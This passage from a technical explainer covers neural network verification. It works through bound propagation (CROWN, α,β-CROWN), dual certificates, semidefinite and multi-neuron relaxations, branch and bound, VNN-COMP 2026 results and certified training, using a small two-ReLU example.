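The method replaces an activation with a line that is never below it if its coefficient is positive, and with a line that is never above it if its coefficient is negative, so neither replacement can lower the expression. Step 3 uses exact equations, so it doesn't change the expression's value. The bound is therefore sound: the final linear function is at least as high as the real score at every input in the box.

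The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN computes those first. It treats each z in turn as if it were the network's output and runs the same procedure on the layers before it. For m layers of n neurons each, the work grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report that a network with over 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core. The procedure also works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, with tangents and chords as the lines.

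Loose limits on the intermediate values make the final bound much looser. If the example's limits were −4 and 4 instead of −2 and 2, the upper line would be z/2 + 2 and the final bound would be 5, worse than IBP. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect when they split networks across two processors and used IBP for some of the intermediate limits to save communication. The final bounds moved by about 2.5 to 5.6 in networks with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in a network with six layers. The bounds remained sound, but a bound that is off by hundreds is unlikely to prove anything useful.

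Backward substitution is still central to current tools. *α,β-CROWN*, which won the verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024, builds a linear lower bound on a margin and checks whether the bound's minimum over the box is positive, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). If the result is inconclusive, the tool splits the problem into cases.

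### Choosing the slopes

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a sound lower line, but some slopes give much better bounds. Earlier methods, such as Fast-Lin, used the same slope for the lower and upper lines. Zhang and colleagues instead set α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This increased the perturbation size they could certify on their large networks by up to 26%. DeepPoly, a closely related method, also sets α to either 0 or 1.

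The area rule considers each ReLU on its own and can choose badly for the network as a whole. The score a₁ + a₂ cannot show this, because all its coefficients are positive and its upper bound never uses a lower line. Changing one sign is enough. Let y = a₁ − a₂, whose true maximum is 2, at x = (1, 1). Backward substitution now uses the lower line for a₂:

y ≤ z₁/2 + 1 − αz₂ = (½ − α)x₁ + (½ + α)x₂ + 1.

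The maximum of the right-hand side over the box is 2 if α is at most ½, and 1 + 2α if α is larger. Since u and |l| are equal here, the area rule sets α to 1, and the bound is 3. Even IBP gives a tighter bound of 2. A full triangle would avoid the problem because it keeps both lower edges, while CROWN must use a single lower line.

α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. The bound is a function of the slopes, so a computer can differentiate it as it would a training loss. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compute the gradient, move every slope in the direction that improves the bound, clip the slopes to between 0 and 1, and repeat. Each step requires one more full backward pass. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the same loop and treats DeepPoly as the special case with no steps.

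For y, the gradient pushes α down from 1. The bound is 2.6 at α = 0.8 and 2.4 at α = 0.7. For a threshold of 2.5, the verifier can stop at 0.7, although continuing to α = ½ would give the exact answer of 2.

If the intermediate limits l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But α-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than that linear program, because its slopes affect the intermediate limits. Suppose one more ReLU follows, with output g = max(0, y). Slopes of 1 give limits of −3 and 3 on y, so the new ReLU's upper line is y/2 + 1.5. A linear program with these limits can bound y by 2, but the upper line stays the same, so its bound on g is 2.5. Slopes of ½ tighten the limits on y to −2 and 2, which changes the line to y/2 + 1 and lowers the bound on g to 2, its true maximum. A linear program cannot make the same improvement by treating l and u as variables,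 because the constraints would no longer be linear.

Xu and colleagues found that this happens in practice too. Their optimised bounds soon became tighter than those from a linear program built with the initial limits, and computing them could be one or two orders of magnitude faster. A second linear program, built with the improved limits, gave slightly tighter bounds still. The slopes take up a lot of memory, and took more than the network's weights when Vorobyov and Ilyushin combined α-CROWN with case splitting.

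### Certificates from the dual problem

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best slopes, but the bound is sound wherever the descent stops. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) use linear programming duality to explain why.

Every linear program has a dual. In a maximisation problem like this one, the original program looks for the point with the highest score. The dual looks for multipliers, one for each constraint, such that adding up the multiplied constraints gives an upper limit on the score. The multipliers on inequalities must not be negative, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number would reverse it. For the original score of a₁ + a₂, multipliers of 1 on these three inequalities are enough:

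- a₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1
- a₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1
- x₁ ≤ 1

Their sum is a₁ + a₂ + x₁ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 3. Since (z₁ + z₂)/2 equals x₁, this simplifies to a₁ + a₂ ≤ 3. The three multipliers are a certificate because anyone can check them with a line of arithmetic, without knowing or trusting the program that found them.

The slopes in α-CROWN are multipliers too. The lower line a ≥ αz is a weighted average of the inequalities a ≥ z and a ≥ 0, with weights α and 1 − α. A weighted average of true inequalities is also true, so a poorly chosen α can loosen the bound but cannot make it invalid.

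For a ReLU network, Wong and Kolter showed that the dual bound can be computed in a single backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients in training. The pass carries coefficients back through the transposed weights and adds up the constants along the way. At an unstable ReLU, it multiplies a positive coefficient by u/(u − l) and a negative one by α. This is the same arithmetic as backward substitution. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l) everywhere rather than searching for the best slopes, because any choice in the allowed range is a valid dual solution. In the example this is ½, which happens to give the exact bound on y.

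Salman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the best dual solution gives the same bound as the relaxed problem it comes from. In practice, a poor optimiser may not find that solution, but the looser bound it gives is still sound.

Searching for a high-scoring point instead does not guarantee an upper bound, because the search may stop short of the set's maximum, as a relaxed adversary's search may. Inside the two triangles, an optimiser could stop at x = (0.5, 0) with both activations at 0.85. The score there is 1.7, which is not an upper bound because the true maximum is 2.

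The distinction also matters for linear programs. A solver that approaches the optimum through a series of feasible points has no valid bound until it finishes, unless it also keeps a dual solution. In that case, it can stop at any time and report a valid bound.

Wong and Kolter also suggest running the check on new inputs once the network is in use. If the check proves that no change within the box can alter the network's prediction, the input cannot be an adversarial perturbation, within that box, of an input the network would classify differently. Otherwise, the check flags the input. It never misses such a perturbation, but it also flags some harmless inputs, partly because the relaxation is loose.

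### The semidefinite relaxation

Proving the example's property without splitting into cases requires a relaxation that handles the two ReLUs jointly. Raghunathan and colleagues start by describing a ReLU exactly, using a product: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The last condition forces a to be 0 or z. Similarly, an input lies between −1 and 1 exactly when its square is at most 1.

Products are not linear, so the method introduces a new variable for each product of two quantities, such as x₁x₂ or a₁², and arranges these variables in a matrix. For real inputs, every entry is the product of two numbers. The relaxation only requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means each entry is the dot product of two vectors. Optimising a linear score over such matrices is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with reliable solvers.

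Each quantity in the network thus becomes a vector. A fixed vector e of length 1 stands for the number 1, and the value of any quantity is its component along e. Actual inputs correspond to the case where all the vectors point along e or directly against it. These vectors satisfy all the constraints, so the relaxation is sound.

The geometry gives the bound for the example. The vectors x₁ and x₂ have length at most 1. The condition a(a − z) = 0 now says that a is perpendicular to a − z, which places a on the sphere that has z as a diameter. The component of a along e is therefore at most half the component of z plus half the length of z. Adding this up for both ReLUs gives

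score ≤ (component of x₁ along e) + (‖x₁ + x₂‖ + ‖x₁ − x₂‖)/2.

The first term is at most 1. The squares of the two lengths add up to 2‖x₁‖² + 2‖x₂‖², which is at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. The bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which proves the property.

The bound is still higher than 2, because the relaxation reaches 2.41 when x₁ = e and x₂ is perpendicular to e. This gives x₂ the value 0 and its square the value 1, which is impossible for a real number.

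| Method | Bound in the example | What produces the bound | Proves the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | z₁ = z₂ = 2, which would need x₁ = 2 | No |
| Triangle or CROWN | 3 | Both ReLUs return 1.5 when given 1 | No |
| Semidefinite | 2.41 | x₂ has the value 0 but its square has the value 1 | Yes |

The triangle can be tighter than the semidefinite relaxation for a single ReLU, but the semidefinite relaxation gains an advantage when many ReLUs share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues considered random networks with d inputs between −1 and 1, m ReLUs, weights of 1 or −1, and the sum of the activations as the score. The triangle bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m and d grow together, the ratio between the two bounds grows at least as fast as √d.

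They also tested both relaxations on three networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the networks had been trained with this semidefinite relaxation. For each network, they counted how many of 1,000 test images PGD found a mistake on and how many each relaxation failed to certify.

| How the network was trained | Mistakes found by PGD | Not certified, semidefinite | Not certified, triangle |
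|---|---|---|---|
| To lower a bound on its gradients | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| To lower a triangle-based bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| On examples found by PGD | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The true error rate on these images lies between the PGD figure and the lower of the two certification figures. On the network trained with PGD examples, the triangle bound certified none of the images, while the semidefinite bound narrowed the error rate to between 9% and 18%. PGD had come close to getting most of the images that the semidefinite bound failed to certify misclassified, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of them. The triangle bound did well only on the network trained for it, where a typical input made about 20% of the hidden units switch between on and off, compared with 75% in the network trained on its gradients.

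On small networks with at most 500 hidden units each, the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about 5. The semidefinite program's matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, and the time to solve the program grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at around 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

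Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used an earlier version of the idea in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). They bounded the gradient of a network with one hidden layer over all possible inputs. The resulting semidefinite program depends only on the weights, so they could solve it once per pair of classes and reuse the result for every image. Solving it for all pairs took about eight hours per network. Any choice of multipliers in the program's dual also gives a valid bound. These bounds are often loose because they cover inputs far from any real image.

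Chiu and colleagues get part of the benefit of the semidefinite relaxation with much less computation. They consider input regions that are balls, which limit the total size of the perturbation, instead of boxes, which limit the change to each pixel. CROWN constructs its lines for the smallest box around the ball, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a colour image with 3,072 values. Their method, SDP-CROWN, keeps CROWN's slopes and uses the semidefinite relaxation to compute a better constant term for the ball, with only one extra parameter per layer.

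On a network with about 65,000 neurons that classifies small colour photographs, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images. A much cruder method, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, certified 47.5%. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. The improvement comes from no longer replacing the ball-shaped input region with a box, so it does not carry over to regions that are already boxes.

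## Tightening the bound and finding its limits

The triangle relaxation gave the network with two ReLUs a bound of 3, although its true maximum is 2 and the threshold is 2.5. When a bound is this loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately, or add constraints that every real input satisfies but the relaxation left out, and the best current tools do both.

### Splitting into cases

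In the example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The two ReLUs receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the harm score is the sum of their outputs, a₁ + a₂. Branch and bound splits on a ReLU by treating the inputs that turn it off separately from those that turn it on. Within each case that ReLU is linear, so the triangle relaxation is unnecessary for it.

| Case | Upper limit on the score | Bound |
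|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1 | 3 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |

If z₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ is 0 and the triangle for the other ReLU gives a bound of 2, so this case needs no further splitting. If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ equals x₁ + x₂, but the other triangle still allows a score of 3. Splitting this case on z₂ removes the last triangle and gives a bound of 2 on each side. Every input belongs to at least one of the three final cases, called leaves, so no input scores above 2 and the property holds.

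Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, but the proof needed only three leaves, because the case z₁ ≤ 0 never had to be split. In a large network almost all of the work saved comes from settling cases early in this way. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe the general procedure as a loop:

1. Take a case from the list and compute an upper bound on its score.
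2. If the bound is no higher than the threshold, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, find the input where the bound is highest and run the real network on it. If the real score exceeds the threshold, report a violation and stop.
4. If it doesn't, the violation was a false alarm. Pick an unstable ReLU, split the case on it, and put both halves on the list.

If the list runs out, the property holds. The loop must end, because once every ReLU in a case is fixed on or off, a verifier can settle that case exactly. At worst, though, the verifier has to go through every on/off pattern.

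A verifier can also split the input region. This suits aircraft controllers like ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, so halving each input's range makes 32 smaller boxes. Halving the range of every colour value in a small photograph would make 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so tools for image networks usually split on ReLUs instead.

The number of leaves depends heavily on which ReLU the verifier splits first. Older rules pick ReLUs whose inputs have a wide range, or whose average effect on the bound is large. Li and colleagues give an example where the ReLU with the wider range is the worse choice. One ReLU has an input between −2 and 18, and another has an input between −4 and 4. At the false alarm, their inputs are 8 and 0. The upper line of the wide ReLU is 1 too high, while the upper line of the narrow one is 2 too high, so splitting the narrow one removes twice the error.

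Their rule therefore considers both each ReLU's error at the false alarm and how strongly that ReLU affects the bound. In the two-ReLU network, the original bound was x₁ + 2, which is highest when x₁ = 1, whatever x₂ is. Li and colleagues' formula breaks the tie by choosing x₂ = −1. At that input, the relaxation allows a₁ to be 1 when its true value is 0, but is exact for a₂, so the rule splits on z₁. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, the bound is highest at (1, 1), where all the error comes from a₂, so the rule splits on z₂ and reproduces the three-leaf proof. On networks that classify MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the rule needed fewer cases and less time than established rules.

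### Bounding thousands of cases at once

A hard problem may produce many thousands of cases, so solving a linear program for each would be slow. Backward substitution is much faster, but its last step maximises over the whole input box and leaves out the inequality that defines the case. β-CROWN, the source of the β in α,β-CROWN, puts that inequality back.

The leaves above happened not to need it, but a small change to the score shows how it works. Add x₂ to the score and take the case z₁ ≤ 0. Backward substitution gives an upper limit of (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which reaches 2 at (1, 1). That input has z₁ = 2, so it doesn't belong to the case at all. Within the case, −z₁ is never negative, so adding β times −z₁ cannot lower the limit for any β ≥ 0. The limit becomes

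(½ − β)(x₁ + x₂) + 1,

and at β = ½ it is 1, the true maximum for this case.

The number β is a dual multiplier, like the slopes in α-CROWN. Any nonnegative β gives a sound bound, and gradient descent can improve the slopes and the βs together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this turns computing the bounds for thousands of cases into large matrix multiplications, which a GPU can run in parallel.

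### The convex relaxation barrier

Splitting would matter less if better relaxations could prove most properties without it. By 2019, researchers had published many methods that relax one layer at a time, including IBP, CROWN and the dual method of Wong and Kolter. Salman and colleagues put them into a common framework and asked how good the best possible method of this kind would be.

For a ReLU network, the best layer-by-layer relaxation uses the full triangle for every unstable ReLU and the tightest input range that such a relaxation can provide for each ReLU. Finding these ranges requires going through the network layer by layer and solving two linear programs per neuron, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. They covered MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of several sizes, some trained normally and others trained to be robust, and compared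 the results with Wong and Kolter's faster bound, PGD and an exact solver.

Despite all this computation, the best relaxation was only slightly better than Wong and Kolter's. For each image, the team compared the largest perturbation size that the relaxation could certify as harmless with the smallest at which PGD changed the network's answer. The size found by PGD was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. If the relaxation certified changes of up to 0.02, for instance, PGD might first succeed anywhere between 0.03 and 0.1.

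Much of this gap must come from the relaxation, although a weak PGD attack could also produce a gap like this. The team also measured the share of images on which some allowed perturbation causes a mistake, and there the best relaxation did not come much closer to the exact solver's answers either.

The dual problems described earlier start from a relaxed network. Salman and colleagues proved that a dual built from the original network, with its exact ReLUs, gives the same bound as the best layer-by-layer relaxation, not a tighter one. This is because once the multipliers are fixed, the dual splits into a separate problem for each ReLU, which is to maximise a linear function over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same maximum over a graph as over the smallest convex set containing it, and for a ReLU that set is the triangle. The result also covers sigmoids, step functions and max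 pooling with windows that don't overlap.

In the two-ReLU network, the barrier is the triangle bound of 3.

### Constraints that get past it

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each nonlinear step as a function of its own input z alone. Salman and colleagues noted that their framework does not cover the semidefinite relaxation or a 2018 method that describes each ReLU in terms of the whole previous layer. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues developed the 2018 method further in 2020.

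Each of these constraints still concerns a single ReLU. In the example, a₁ is the larger of 0 and x₁ + x₂. Since x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative, a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, which proves the property without any splitting. A one-step proof therefore doesn't require handling the ReLUs jointly, as the semidefinite relaxation does. The triangle could not produce these inequalities because it uses only the sum z₁, not the separate values of x₁ and x₂. A ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many such constraints, so a verifier has to search for the few that improve the bound.

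A multi-neuron constraint instead links the outputs of several ReLUs directly. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, construct one by fixing its coefficients and then searching for the smallest valid constant. For the example, take

(a₁ − z₁/2) + (a₂ − z₂/2) ≤ d,

where ½ is the slope of both upper lines. The two triangles only guarantee this for d = 2. To do better, the method goes through the four on/off combinations of the two ReLUs. The left-hand side equals x₁ if both are on, −x₁ if both are off, x₂ if only the first is on and −x₂ if only the second is on. None of these exceeds 1, so d = 1 is valid. Since z₁/2 + z₂/2 is x₁, the constraint says that a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, and the bound falls to 2. The case split has happened only while deriving the constraint, and afterwards a single inequality does the work for the whole network.

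The computation required grows quickly with the number of ReLUs in a group. If the coefficients of d ReLUs may be −1, 0 or 1 and at least two must be nonzero, there are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations, or 4 for two ReLUs, 20 for three and 72 for four. Shmuel and Katz limited themselves to groups of two or three from one layer. They chose the groups with a rule adapted from branch and bound, because the ReLUs most worth splitting on are probably also the most worth constraining. They used the new constraints only before the first split.

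They tested this in Marabou, an established verifier, on 344 robustness problems for small MNIST networks, with almost four hours allowed for each. Marabou solved 202 problems with the single-neuron method DeepPoly and 301 with the selected multi-neuron constraints. With constraints on nearly all the neurons it solved only 94, because computing them took so much of the time. The fuller set did better on one network that includes a softmax, solving all 36 problems compared with 29 for the selected constraints. On many easy problems, DeepPoly alone was fastest.

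Multi-neuron constraints often serve as cutting planes, which are inequalities that remove part of the relaxed set without removing any real input that could violate the property. Branch and bound can supply other cutting planes from cases it has already settled. Suppose a verifier has shown that no violation occurs with ReLU 3 on and ReLU 7 off. If s₃ and s₇ equal 1 when those ReLUs are on and 0 when off, then any violation must satisfy s₃ ≤ s₇. The relaxation lets these variables take values between 0 and 1, so adding the inequality can tighten the bound in all the remaining cases. BICCOS, a cutting-plane extension included in α,β-CROWN, finds constraints this way.

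### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The seventh annual verification competition, VNN-COMP 2026, shows what these methods can verify. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and most tools ran on a cloud machine with a single 24 GB GPU. Each benchmark had its own time limits, but tools earned no bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark got 100 points, so the maximum score was 2,400.

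| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Violations found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The winner settled 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came a close second, although its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Both verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU.

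SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found almost as many violations as the leading tools but far fewer proofs. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, 139 of the 186 properties are true. The winner proved all of them, usually in a few seconds each, while SuperSimple proved 54. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark that excluded every property CROWN could prove alone, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none.

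The leading tool's results on five benchmarks show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered by each property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | All states within fixed limits, 2–6 variables | 12 of 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of an image's 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
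| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to each of 3,072 values | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained for verification | Six convolutional networks | Changes of up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 to each value | 38 of 60 |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's 138 million parameters suggest. Some of the properties concern a change to a single pixel, and Ladner and colleagues don't report how large the changes are. If a change is small enough, nearly every ReLU stays on or off throughout the input region, so the network is almost linear there and a verifier has little to relax or split. α,β-CROWN finished 15 of the 18 proofs in less than half a minute each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each.

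The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer, and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind, to make them easier to verify. They also removed images that PGD could cause the models to misclassify or that a CROWN-like method could easily certify, so the result of 123 out of 200 covers only the harder images. Transformers are hard to verify partly because attention multiplies activations together and passes the results through a softmax, and a verifier has to relax these operations as well.

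Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems in one to two seconds each. No other tool came close to this result, but ACT finished tenth overall, with ten penalised answers on other benchmarks. Its claim may be correct, but this benchmark is poorly suited to checking it. Because the easily attacked images were removed, the benchmark may contain no known violation that would expose a false proof, as its designers warn.

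Verification tools can time out even on networks trained to be verifiable. Before the competition, the designer of the last benchmark in the table ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems involving such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 5% of the problems overall, and on 14% for the worst network.

### When the verifier is wrong

The competition penalises a tool for "proving" something false, but also for reporting a violation with an invalid input or none. A newcomer called Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer traced invalid inputs to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out violations. The single penalty for α,β-CROWN was probably for an invalid input too, because no other tool answered that problem and so none could have supplied a violation that refuted a proof. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on one benchmark of small text classifiers.

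A tool can also avoid a penalty without having proved anything. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound. Yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and penalised it only twice. On these problems, a thorough search that found no violation was usually a good guide to whether the property held. The competition can't distinguish such a verdict from a proof, because it penalises a false claim of proof only if another tool produces a violation. Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, also include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees.

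Organisers therefore need problems whose answers they know in advance. One benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles, 50 of which have solutions, into ReLU networks, much as the argument that verification is NP-complete does. Four tools solved all 100. SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on this benchmark.

Another benchmark, which follows earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, contains planted violations that PGD rarely finds. Of its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found violations in 45, Vibecheck in 39, NeuralSAT in 13 and PyRAT in 7. SuperSimple, whose only attack is PGD, found none. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark, which may have helped their tool, but Vibecheck also found most of the planted violations.

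Rounding errors are harder to test for. A GPU working with 32-bit numbers keeps only about seven significant digits, so a computed upper bound can be slightly below the true one. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT's developers say it remains sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

In earlier years, the competition's rules added to the problem by counting an input as a violation even if it broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. This could enlarge the input region, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a violation, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers check the output in one fixed software environment so that their verdict is reproducible.

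Having verifiers output their proofs would be a better remedy for bugs. For the two-ReLU network, the proof would list the three leaves and the multipliers that establish each leaf's bound. A small separate program could check that the leaves cover every input and that the multipliers establish the bounds, without trusting the verifier's splitting rules or GPU code. The checker would have to use exact arithmetic or careful rounding, and a proof with a million leaves would be very large. Several research groups are working on such verifiers. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which still accepts a claim that a property holds without a proof.

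### Running out of memory

Memory also limits the verification of larger networks, because bound propagation needs far more of it than running the network does. The verifier must store the weights, the coefficients it carries backwards through the layers, and the slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of sharing this memory load between two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the backward coefficients across GPUs. One test network had 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, so its first weight matrix alone took about 4 GB. CROWN needed 26.8 GB on one GPU and 13.5 GB on each of two. On a network with two layers of 256 units, the bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly. But in deeper networks, the method falls back on IBP for some of the intermediate bounds, which produced the loose bounds described earlier.

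The alternative, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Each GPU collects the missing parts of a layer's weight matrix just before processing that layer and deletes them afterwards. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds are bitwise identical. On wide networks, this cut memory use before the calculation by 80–90%, but peak memory use by only 34–39%, because each GPU still holds all the backward coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for one of the competition's larger CIFAR-100 networks.

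In branch and bound, the slopes are the main use of memory, because the verifier handles many cases at once and must store slopes for the unstable neurons in each. Adding GPUs to hold the weights therefore helps little with the hardest problems, which need the most splitting.

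## Training a network so that it can be verified

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. For x between −1 and 2, both of these formulas give 0 when x is negative, x when it lies between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is larger:

- Difference: max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)
- Nested: 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x))

In the difference of two ReLUs, IBP bounds the terms by [0, 2] and [0, 1], so it can only place the output in [−1, 2]. In the nested formula, the inner ReLU lies in [0, 2], so the outer one receives a number in [−1, 1] and returns one in [0, 1]. IBP then gives the output's exact range, [0, 1]. The nested formula comes from Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, uses it to build larger networks that IBP can bound exactly.

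Ordinary training does not favor the nested kind, because its loss depends only on the network's outputs for particular inputs. The weights can grow large and many ReLUs can stay unstable, both of which loosen the bounds. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) note in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that verifiers can certify only a small percentage of the images on which a normally trained network withstands attack.

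Adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst inputs that PGD can find, does not solve this. It makes attacks fail more often, but *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of images that could be certified usually stayed low with every relaxation tried. One example is the earlier MNIST network trained on PGD examples, for which the triangle relaxation certified no images.

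### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training lowers a provable bound on the network's worst-case loss. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. Training usually lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is

log(1 + the sum of exp(wrong logit − right logit) over all the wrong classes).

The loss is close to 0 when the right logit is far above the others. To get the IBP loss for a training image, a computer does the following:

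1. Run IBP on the box of allowed changes around the image, which gives a lower and an upper limit for every logit.
2. Take the lower limit for the right class and the upper limits for all the wrong ones.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss of these worst-case logits.

Cross-entropy rises when a wrong logit rises or the right one falls, so no input in the box can have a higher loss than the IBP loss. Suppose there are two classes, and the unaltered image has a right logit of 2 and a wrong logit of 1, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.31. If IBP limits the right logit to [1, 3] and the wrong one to [0, 2], the worst-case logits are 1 and 2, and the IBP loss is 1.31. When the IBP loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), every wrong logit's upper limit is below the right logit's lower limit, so the image is certified.

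The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) are functions of the weights, so gradient descent can lower the IBP loss like any other loss. At each linear layer, IBP multiplies the half-widths of its intervals by |W|, which pushes training towards smaller weights and stable ReLUs. This makes the network easier to bound but also restricts what it can learn, and Baader and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy as severe.

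Networks can also be trained with bounds other than IBP. Wong and Kolter used their dual bound to train an MNIST classifier whose test error was provably below 5.8% under any attack that changed each pixel by less than 0.1.

### Mixing the bound with an attack

The most accurate networks that verifiers can certify come from a compromise between adversarial and certified training. *MTL-IBP*, one of the losses in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), is a weighted sum:

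loss = (1 − κ) × attack loss + κ × IBP loss

The attack loss is the cross-entropy at the worst input that PGD finds in the box. The method is ordinary adversarial training at κ = 0 and pure IBP training at κ = 1. Raising κ generally makes the network less accurate but easier to certify, so the verifier has less work to do.

The true worst-case loss lies between the attack loss and the IBP loss, so the MTL-IBP loss may be above or below it. If the attack loss is 0.4, the IBP loss is 2.0 and κ is 0.25, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.8, but the true worst case could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.0. Certifying the network therefore requires running a sound verifier after training, even if the MTL-IBP loss is low. That verifier can be much tighter than IBP and can split the problem into cases, so training only has to produce a network that it can verify.

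The right value of κ depends heavily on the network. One of the small vision transformers in the verification competition was trained with an IBP weight of 0.01. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) used 10⁻¹⁵ for an 18-layer image classifier, presumably because IBP's bounds become enormous in a deep network.

Durand also describes a related method, SABR, which runs IBP on a smaller box centred on an input that an attack has found. The smaller box gives tighter bounds, so it restricts the network less. But SABR leaves out part of the input region, so its training loss isn't a bound on the worst case either.

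### The price in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give the following results for the six MTL-IBP networks in the 2026 competition. The designer of these networks describes them as state of the art. The certified accuracies and timeouts come from the α,β-CROWN runs described earlier, which covered 10,000 images per network.

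| Dataset and allowed change per colour value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
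| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

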